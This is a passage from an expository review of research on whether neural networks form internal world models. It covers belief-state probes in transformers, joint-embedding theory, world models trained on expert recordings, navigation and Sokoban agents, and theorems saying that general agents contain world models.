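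At the start, the machine is equally likely to be about to print the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. The reader then sees a 1, which rules out the fixed 0. The starting probability of printing the fixed 1 was 1/3, and that of printing a random digit that came out as 1 was 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The random digit comes after the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 comes after the random digit, so in the new belief state the random digit is next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

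In symbols, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the row of current probabilities, x is the new symbol, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ so that the new probabilities sum to one.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
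|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "0, 1", and is 0 only a quarter of the time following "1, 0". A network that merged the two belief states would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well. Similarly, an Othello network could either merge different boards that allow the same moves or represent them separately.

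### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. Someone reading the letters can assign a probability to each hidden state. These three probabilities sum to one, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new letter moves the point. Because the same update rule applies repeatedly, the points that can be reached form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

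The researchers recorded the 64 activations at the network's last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear map from these to the three probabilities in the correct belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in considerable detail. A map fitted to only 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers paired the inputs with the wrong belief states, the mapped points all landed in the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the fractal. The fractal sharpened gradually during training.

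A second process prints two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between the next-digit odds (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next digit.

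No single layer contained all 36 belief states, however, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to find them. The last layer only needs to encode the probabilities for the next digit and can drop everything else, so a probe of that layer alone would have missed most of the structure.

A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must hold the full belief state in its latent state. For transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols, the researchers propose this only as a hypothesis, which their results support. The belief states also don't have to be linearly readable. One hand-built transformer predicts the second process perfectly, yet no linear map recovers its belief states. The linear form in the trained networks is therefore an empirical finding about training rather than a mathematical necessity.

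Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states, and they didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like the update above. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues looked at how the beliefs form. They found that the intermediate representations are also fractals but differ from the ideal observer's, and they relate the difference to the kinds of update a transformer's design allows.

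### Recovering the transitions

A belief state describes what an observer should currently believe about a system's hidden state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) asked whether a transformer's activations also reveal how the hidden states follow one another, and whether changing the activations has the right effect. An exploratory version appeared in May 2026, and a revision has since replaced its design and main results.

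The processes in the revised study have four hidden states and six symbols. They share the same rule for moving between states but differ in how much the symbols reveal about the state. In the "easy" version, three of the four states each emit one particular symbol 72 to 78 per cent of the time. In the "hard" version, all four states emit the six symbols at similar rates.

X trained five networks on each version, then sorted their activations into four groups by similarity and matched each group to a hidden state. Counting how often one group followed another gave estimated transition probabilities, which could be compared with the true ones. The intervention replaced the activations at one position with the average of a group. If the groups work as states, the network should then give each symbol the same probability as the corresponding hidden state does. The table gives the distance from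 the correct probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transitions, shuffled groups | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Output, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Output, correct group inserted | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
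| Output, wrong group inserted | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy version, untrained networks appear almost as successful as trained ones, giving nearly the same transitions. When a symbol usually reveals the state, even random weights preserve enough information about recent symbols for the groups to line up with the states. The recovered transitions are therefore hardly *learned*, in Li and colleagues' sense. The medium version gives the best evidence, because training improved the transitions and inserting the correct group moved the output in the right direction.

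A different kind of intervention gave the same ordering. X replaced a network's activations with those from another sequence, from either the same group or a different one. If a group acts as one state, swaps within it should change the output less than swaps between groups. Swaps between groups changed the output more than swaps within groups by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard version. A second rule for moving between the hidden states also produced good transitions in the easy version and none in the hard one.

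X concludes from the hard version that useful states can disappear when the symbols carry little information about them. But training stopped once a network came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which was too lenient. Under the published probabilities, an observer told the hidden state every time would gain only about 0.019 nats per symbol over one who always predicted the symbols' average frequencies, so a network could have met the target while ignoring the sequence. The trained networks ended 0.0190 nats short of the best predictor on average, so they had probably learned almost nothing from the sequence, which would explain why the states were absent.

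The method also holds the networks to a standard that an ideal observer couldn't meet. In the easy version, the best possible guess at the hidden state before seeing the next symbol is right only 55.7 per cent of the time, and a series of best guesses doesn't change in the same way as the true states do. A network that represents the probability of each state perfectly might therefore get a mediocre score for its transitions. Sorting its activations into four groups discards the difference between a state that is nearly certain and one that is only somewhat more likely than the others, a difference that Shai and colleagues found their networks preserve.

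X's networks contained the beliefs in a form that a linear probe could read. In the easy version, the probe accounted for 92.5 per cent of the variation, but probes of untrained networks did about equally well, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the Mess3 fractal became clearer with training.

### Making neighbouring pictures agree

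The networks in these experiments learned by predicting symbols. *Joint-embedding prediction* instead trains an encoder on pairs of related pictures, such as successive frames of a video, without reconstructing them. The encoder turns each picture into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes one embedding predictable from the other.

LeJEPA, a method by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, prevents collapse (identical outputs for every picture) by requiring the encoder's outputs across many pictures to follow a standard bell curve in every direction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a form of the method with no separate predictor. The encoder has to give neighbouring pictures outputs that are as similar as possible, while keeping its outputs overall spread out.

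Their example is a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. Two angles, z₁ and z₂, fix its position, and the encoder receives a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs two numbers. Nobody tells it about angles. The theorem gives conditions under which the best possible encoder must output

h(z) = Qz,

where z is the pair of angles, suitably scaled, and Q is a rotation or a reflection. This is what recovery up to a linear map means here. The two outputs might be 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, for instance. Neither of them is the shoulder angle, but 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second gives z₁ exactly, so a linear probe can read it. Takens's theorem promised a copy of the state that might be bent, whereas this copy is straight and preserves distances.

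*DSReg* (2026), which aims to recover each variable separately, points out that LeJEPA alone can't distinguish the true variables from a rotated mixture of them. A representation that may be mixed in this way is weaker than one with a separate output for each joint. The mixing may not matter much for planning, but finding where the network represents the shoulder still requires a probe with labelled examples.

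### Why straight beats bent

The proof assumes that each true variable follows a bell curve and drifts at random from one picture to the next:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh random noise and ρ, between zero and one, is the correlation between neighbouring moments. Suppose ρ is 0.9. If the encoder outputs z itself, its outputs for neighbouring pictures have a correlation of 0.9. If it outputs a quantity based on the square of z, the correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, and for one based on the cube it is 0.73. Since the outputs must all have the same spread, a lower correlation means a larger average difference between neighbours. The mean squared difference for one output is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 for the straight version and 0.38 for the squared one. Mixing in any bent component makes the result worse, so the straight version wins.

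The guarantee depends on many assumptions. The true variables must be independent of each other, and each must keep the same distribution over time, with additive noise. The encoder needs as many outputs as there are variables, and the pictures must determine the variables' values. Training must have unlimited data and find the best solution. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the conditions on independence, stability and noise, the guarantee holds only for variables with bell-shaped distributions. An encoder might still do well in other worlds, but this isn't guaranteed.

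A further result covers imperfect training. If the encoder's difference between neighbours exceeds the minimum by δ, and the spread of its outputs is off by ε, the mean squared error of the recovered variables is at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.06, which is small for variables with a variance of one. With ρ = 0.999, it is about 30, which is too large to be useful. Successive pictures are so alike at this value of ρ that almost any encoder gives them similar outputs, so they provide little training signal.

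In tests on artificial worlds with up to 4,096 variables, linear probes recovered over 99.9 per cent of the variation when the settings were suitable. The researchers also tried encoders with too few outputs. With eight true variables and four outputs, the encoder kept four dimensions of the world nearly intact and lost the other four, rather than mixing a little of everything into each output. All eight variables were equally predictable, so training did not favour any of them, and it is still unclear what determines which dimensions are kept.

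### An arm that drifts and an arm with a goal

For the arm, the researchers generated 100,000 pairs of pictures in which the angles drifted at random, as the theorem requires. When neighbouring pictures had a correlation of 0.9 or higher, a linear function of the two outputs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the angles. At a correlation of 0.3, it accounted for 67 per cent.

They then took pairs from 10,000 recordings of an arm that a trained program was steering towards targets, and found much poorer recovery. The first column of results below gives the share of variation in the encoder's outputs that a linear function of the angles explains. The other two go in the opposite direction, from outputs to angles, as a probe does. (Negative values are worse than always guessing the average.)

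| Frames between the two pictures | Angles to outputs | Outputs to shoulder | Outputs to wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues report that recovery from these goal-directed recordings never exceeds 0.5. That is true of the first column, but on the measure relevant to probing, the best encoder reached about 0.8 for both joints, compared with 0.95 for random drift. Goal-directed data therefore harmed the representation, but the best encoder still captured much of both angles.

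It is also hard to tell which feature of the recordings did the harm. The angles didn't follow bell curves, and the wrist angle changed faster than the shoulder angle. The shoulder turned past a half circle in 13.6 per cent of cases, and no encoder could tell an arm at 190 degrees from one at −170 degrees because the pictures are identical. The researchers also tested every encoder on pictures of the randomly drawn positions, which favoured the encoders trained on random drift. Testing each encoder on both kinds of picture would have shown whether a poor result came from a bad representation or from pictures unlike those used in training.

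They advise collecting data by exploring in all directions instead of only pursuing goals. That fits the earlier results for taxi routes and Othello, where networks trained on random moves did better than those trained on efficient routes or championship games.

The paper's title refers to a world model, but the theorem mainly recovers a state. The dynamics it recovers describe a variable that drifts without any actions. Another theorem shows that planning with the rotated variables gives the same plan as planning with the true ones if the cost function depends only on distances, but it assumes the effects of actions are already known. In the arm experiment, the "plan" was a straight line between two embeddings, with no motor commands. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that a network would still have to learn what actions do.

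### Experts who always do the same thing

A model trained on expert recordings can fail to learn the effects of actions. Suppose a robot always drives east when it is in the hall, because its charger is in that direction. A model can fit every recording from the hall perfectly without using the action, by always predicting that the robot will be one square further east. If a planner then uses the model to predict the result of driving west, the model will still predict a move east. More recordings from the same expert wouldn't expose the mistake.

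Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, built a set of tests for this problem. They trained models on recordings of one task and tested them on another with the same physics. The recordings contain every position and every action in the new task, but the combinations are rare or missing. In Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, so the recorded agent nearly always moves towards the block. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to push the block to a different position and angle. In Extract-Peg, models trained on putting a peg into a slot are tested on pulling it out.

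The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a planner succeeded using each model. LeWorldModel uses LeJEPA's safeguard against collapse and adds a predictor that receives actions. The Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design, but it guards against collapse by requiring that another network be able to infer the action from two successive embeddings. The last model receives the true positions and angles instead of pictures.

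| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (trained on this) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (trained on this) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

Most of LeWorldModel's failure on Avoid-T seems to come from how it represents the pictures, perhaps because an agent in an unusual place relative to the block makes an unusual picture. Nam and colleagues present Avoid-T as an example of a model learning the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions. But in their own comparison, the model in the last column learned from the same biased recordings and succeeded every time, so the recordings contained enough information about how the agent moves. The Sensorimotor World Model, which had to keep information about actions, did not have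 LeWorldModel's problem.

Contact between objects is harder to model than free movement. Even the model with the true state did much worse on Stack-T and Extract-Peg than on its training task. Its one-step prediction error on Stack-T was 476 times its error on Push-T, but it was still small in absolute terms because the Push-T error was only about five millionths. When an agent moves freely, "left" has the same effect almost everywhere, so a few examples in each region are enough. But the effect of pushing a block "left" depends on where the agent touches the block and at what angle, so a new combination can have an effect that the training examples don't cover.

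The researchers also tested directly whether the model partly ignores actions, by changing only the action and measuring how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as expected if the model does ignore actions to some extent. The researchers note that a smaller change isn't necessarily wrong.

Training data doesn't always have to cover every combination of variables. Nam and colleagues prove that if each variable's next value depends on only a few others, and the model has learned these local rules correctly, it can handle a new situation as long as the inputs to each rule are familiar. For example, a robot vacuum that has learned what moving east does near a wall doesn't need to relearn it after someone moves a lamp on the other side of the room. The proof assumes that the model has found the local rules, which it may not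 be able to do from expert recordings alone.

### Following a pendulum

A pendulum with a motor has simple and fully known dynamics. Its angular acceleration is

θ̈ = −ω² sin θ − γθ̇ + κu,

where θ is the angle and θ̇ its rate of change. The terms stand for gravity, friction and the motor's push u. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, asked whether TD-MPC2, an explicit world model for control that predicts its next latent state without reconstructing observations, had recovered these dynamics. They trained 35 copies, five for each of seven settings that varied the size of the latent state, the number of steps predicted in training, and the noise added to the data.

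Each model predicted several steps ahead, and a linear map converted its latent states into observations. The resulting path was compared with the simulator's using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means an error as large as if the model had predicted no movement. The baseline was a memoriser that looked up the most similar recorded situation and copied what happened next.

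| Steps ahead | Model, standard setting | Best rival | Settings that clearly beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.277 | 6 of 7 |
| 25 | −0.013 | 0 (no movement) | 0 of 7 |

The model's lead over the memoriser was largest at ten steps, because the model's score fell only slightly between five and ten steps while the memoriser's fell far more. By ten steps copying had gone wrong, but the model was still near the true path. By 25 steps the models were usually no better than predicting that the pendulum would stay where it was.

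Simulators with deliberately wrong physics can also score above 0.577. Francisco and colleagues ran groups of them for comparison, and one group, in which gravity could be up to 2.7 times too strong or too weak, scored 0.589. The leash distance ignores timing as well, so a model could trace the right path at the wrong speed without lowering its score. The researchers therefore treat a high score as evidence that the paths match, not that the model has recovered the physics.

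In a stronger test, they changed the latent state along the directions to which the encoder was most sensitive, ran the model forward, and compared the effect with that of the same change in the simulator. A relative error of 0 would be perfect, and a model in which the change had no effect would score 1. In the standard setting, the error was 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25. All seven settings had average errors above 1 at 25 steps and also at ten, where the paths had matched best, so ignoring the change would have given a better prediction than the models did.

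The researchers caution that their linear map may miss dynamics that the model stores in a nonlinear form, and that the relevant variables may lie outside the directions they changed. They also note that they tested only TD-MPC2, and that a model trained to reconstruct its observations, such as Dreamer, might behave differently. The interventions started from states with unusually high speeds, selected to be far from anything in the training data, whereas the successful edits to the taxi network were made on ordinary rides. A model might therefore have learned the pendulum's behaviour at normal speeds and still fail this test. Repeating the interventions at familiar speeds would show whether the models had the wrong dynamics altogether or only outside their training range.

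## Agents trained to act without being given a model

Francisco and colleagues' pendulum models had a part trained to predict what would happen next. *Model-free* agents have no such part and learn from reward alone which actions to take. If they do well, they either manage without a world model, as Brooks recommended, or form an implicit one. Some researchers have looked inside particular agents to find out which. Others have tried to prove that any agent with certain abilities must have a world model.

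### Crossing a house without seeing it

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to navigate 3D scans of real houses. Each run starts the agent at a random place and gives it the coordinates of a goal. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Apart from the goal, its only input is its own position and heading relative to the start. It is not told where the walls are or when it has hit one. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. The network is a standard recurrent one with no map-like component.

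The blind agents reached 95.1 per cent of their goals in houses they had not been trained in. To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counted failed runs as zero, and averaged the results. The blind agents scored 62.9 per cent on this measure, compared with 83.0 for an earlier agent with a depth camera. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46.0, even with an oracle that always gave the better direction to turn at a wall.

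The blind agents followed walls too, so they needed some way to detect them. An agent that tries to move forward but hardly changes position has probably hit something. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98 per cent accuracy. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was 96 per cent accurate.

The agents also relied on much older information. When the researchers limited the memory to the latest observation, the agents almost never reached their goal. Performance improved as the memory was extended to about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

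To test what the memory contained, the researchers trained a second agent to make the same journey, starting each run with the first agent's final memory. It cut out the first agent's detours and scored 85.0 for efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9. It did equally well from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat. The memory accounts for only part of the gain, because a second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72. Starting with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same path was no better than starting with an empty one.

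The researchers then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing where an agent could walk within 2.5 metres of the path. The overlap between the drawn and true plans (the area marked as free on both, divided by the area marked as free on either) averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. When an agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent might never have touched the second wall, so the drawing network must have added some general knowledge of houses, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. The plans therefore show less about the agent's memory than a simple linear probe would.

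The memory was also selective. The researchers had less success recovering the agent's past positions from it when those positions were on detours. Remembering a dead end it has already left does little to help an agent reach its goal. This selectivity also helps explain why the second agent took shortcuts.

The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suggest that a camera allows simpler strategies, which would fit Brooks's view of the world as its own best model. But a failed probe is weak evidence that a map is absent, as the first probes of Othello-GPT showed. Even for the blind agents, the evidence doesn't include an intervention on the map. The memory limits show that these agents use old information, and the transplant shows that another agent can learn to use their memories. A more direct test would add a wall to the map in an agent's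 memory and check whether the agent walks around it.

### A plan that researchers can redirect

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on the representations they found inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this version of the puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square, and updates them three times before each move. It learned from reward over 250 million moves.

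The network receives the whole board as input, so finding the board in its activations would show little. The researchers probed for two facts about each square's future: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each variable can be one of the four directions or "never", and its correct value is known only once the game is over.

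A linear probe that read only the 32 activations for a square predicted these values far better than a probe of the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares improved the predictions very little, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Together, the values trace routes from the boxes to the targets.

The researchers saw some of these routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some examples, a direct route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the direct one was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which allowed 15 extra updates, its plan predicted its later actions more accurately. The plans became readable at about the stage of training when extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles.

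For the intervention, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to choose its own route to the boxes, and in the other, a route for a box. Each set had 200 puzzles, made from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. The intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added directions from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

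| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly from one random probe to another. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest and solved the puzzle. This is more informative than the agent's avoidance of a route marked "never" at every step, which is not very surprising.

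A plan represents what will happen if the agent acts as intended, whereas a model of the dynamics, such as the rule T for the robot vacuum, gives the result of any action. To reject a blocked route, the network must compute something about what its moves would do, but the probes did not test for that computation. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from selected examples and is weaker than the evidence that the plans guide its moves.

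### The good regulator theorem

These agents might have formed maps and plans because of their particular tasks or network designs. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) is an early attempt at a general argument. It offers a proof that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

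A regulator responds to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The theorem measures success by the *entropy* of the outcome, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose that on cold days a regulator picks between two heater settings at random, with equal probability, and one setting brings the room to 19 degrees and the other to 21. The entropy on those days is one bit, but it would be zero if the regulator always used the same setting. If two settings lead to the same temperature, using both adds complexity without improving the result. The best and simplest regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system.

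Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that the best regulator follows a fixed rule from states to responses. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model of the system, but it may give the same response to every state. For example, if a cellar stays at the desired 12 degrees all year with the heater off, the best regulator leaves the heater off whatever the weather. Nobody could use this rule to predict anything about the weather or the cellar.

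The theorem also defines success as low entropy, which means only that the outcome is steady, so a regulator that keeps a living room at exactly five degrees counts as perfect. It covers only the best and simplest regulators, so it doesn't apply to one that is merely good or is more complex than necessary.

### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its world if it keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to that world. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. One variable is the agent's decision, and another, the utility, measures how well things turn out.

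*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition. An agent can keep utility high despite changes only if its decisions account for how the direct causes of utility work. It must also account for the causes of those causes, and so on, until it has learned about everything that affects utility.

A program that waters a garden could use a barometer to save water. A low reading usually comes before rain, so the program can wait whenever the reading is low. In ordinary weather, it makes no difference whether the program treats a low reading as a cause of rain or as a sign of it. But if the barometer breaks and always reads low, a program that treats the reading as a cause will let the plants dry out. To decide well both before and after the barometer breaks, a program must distinguish a cause of rain from a sign of it.

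This is a more convincing argument than the good regulator theorem, but it applies only to agents that adapt well to many changes, and only to the parts of the world that affect the utility.

### Finding a probability from a series of choices

In the 2025 theorem, the world stays the same and the goals change. Richens and colleagues assume a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can observe the state. For every pair of states, some sequence of actions must lead from the first to the second, so no change is irreversible.

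A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then eventually return to the dock", and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. A single goal can also combine several sequences with "or". The agent receives a goal and the history so far and chooses one action, without randomness. It is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least 30 per cent of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 60 per cent of the time.

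Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine every transition probability to within a certain error. They call these approximate probabilities a world model. This definition is stricter than that of Li and colleagues, who require only a representation of the current state.

Suppose a robot vacuum in the hall tries to drive over a raised threshold into the kitchen. It succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise rolls back. A researcher who doesn't know this probability can give the robot the following goal, for some number k, and watch its first move. Either

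- go east first, then try the threshold ten times and cross it at most k times, or
- go west first, then try the threshold ten times and cross it more than k times.

The robot can always return to the hall, so its first move only shows which option it is pursuing. The goal has a depth of 21, counting one for the first move and two for each attempt (one for making it and one for getting the required result). The number of crossings follows a binomial distribution, so the robot's best chance with each option is as follows.

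| k | Go east first (at most k crossings) | Go west first (more than k crossings) | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | west |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | west |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | east |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | east |

As the researcher raises k, a perfect robot switches from west to east at k = 7. Dividing by the number of attempts gives 7/10, which is the true probability. (The estimate is exact only because 0.7 is a whole number of tenths.)

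A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option if that option has at least half the chance of the better one. It may therefore go east at k = 6, where the chances are 35 and 65 per cent, or west at k = 7. It can't make the same mistake at k = 5 or k = 8, so it switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

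where n is the depth. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.20 with ten attempts and 0.02 with a thousand. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if it remains competent, in this relative sense, at deep enough goals.

An agent can be very good at short tasks without having learned about rare accidents. Suppose that each attempt also carries a 1 per cent chance of the robot falling down a step. The chance of no falls in ten attempts is 90 per cent, so a perfect robot bets on no falls and the researcher estimates the risk as zero. At least one fall becomes more likely than not only when there are 69 or more attempts.

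### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem does not cover an agent whose goals all end at the next step. If the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen after one move, it needs to learn only which action is more likely to get it there. It will drive east whether the success rates for east and west are 90 and 20 per cent or 60 and 50 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind are compatible with any value between zero and one for any single transition probability. This is because all actions might have the same effects, in which case every choice would be equally good whatever the probabilities were. Choices on the goals with ten attempts do limit a transition probability, because the agent must compare that probability with a number that the researcher can vary.

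They conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the probabilities. This is true of each probability on its own, but the agent's choices still reveal something about how the probabilities compare. If a perfect robot drives east to reach the kitchen, east must be at least as likely to succeed as west. An agent with only immediate goals must therefore still rank its actions correctly, and that ranking contains some information about the world, though not enough to predict what will happen.

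### An experiment with agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They used simpler goals, such as a choice between ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. For the robot at the threshold, the probability of ten successes is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. The probability of two failures is 9 per cent and of three is 2.7 per cent, so a perfect robot switches to ten successes at k = 3. Solving the published formula, P¹⁰ = (1 − P)²·⁵, then gives an estimate of 0.72 for the probability of success.

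The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Setting for maximum depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The procedure still worked fairly well because they performed well on average.

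But these agents were model-based, because each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model that the agent is known to have, not whether a model forms in an agent that was given none.

The errors also suggest that the procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves an average error of about 0.03, which is roughly where the last column levels off. Deeper goals can't reduce this error because it is in the agent's model. Richens and colleagues also argue mathematically that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it matches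 the world.

### From the choices to the inside of the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. An agent's activations determine its choices, so if the choices determine the transition probabilities, the activations must also encode those probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan, though the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), suggests that agents depend on this information.

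The result also doesn't show that the agent represents the probabilities in the sense that Othello-GPT represents a board. A probe reads the board from the activations at a single moment. The recovery procedure needs the agent's responses to a series of goals, and each response reveals only whether one option is better than another. A lookup table like the one for noughts and crosses, but with the right action for every goal and history, would count as a perfect agent. A researcher could recover the 0.7 from it, even though the table doesn't contain that number.

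Such a table would be too large to store for realistic goals. Choosing between at most and more than k crossings in ten attempts covers 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of results, and with 100 attempts there are about 10³⁰. A network of limited size has to compute its choices instead, and it can do so much more compactly by storing the probability once. This makes an internal representation likely, but the argument depends on the network's size, which is not part of the theorem. It also doesn't show whether a simple probe could find the representation.

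The proof relies heavily on the goals themselves. Asking a robot to choose correctly between "at most seven crossings in ten" and "more than seven" is nearly the same as asking it for the probability directly, and it is debatable whether an agent needs this ability to be useful in a house. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small set of goals and that other sets would probably work as well. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, weakens the requirement further by proving a version in which each goal combines only two subgoals.

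Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could toss a coin between the two options of an either-or goal and still count as competent. The options' chances of success add up to one, so the coin toss succeeds with probability 0.5, which is at least half of the best possible chance. A researcher can learn nothing from such an agent's choices. Below this limit, the agent must favour the better option when the difference is large enough, and a researcher can detect the preference by repeating the question. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent without randomness. With 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.25, the maximum error for the threshold rises from 0.017 to 0.023.

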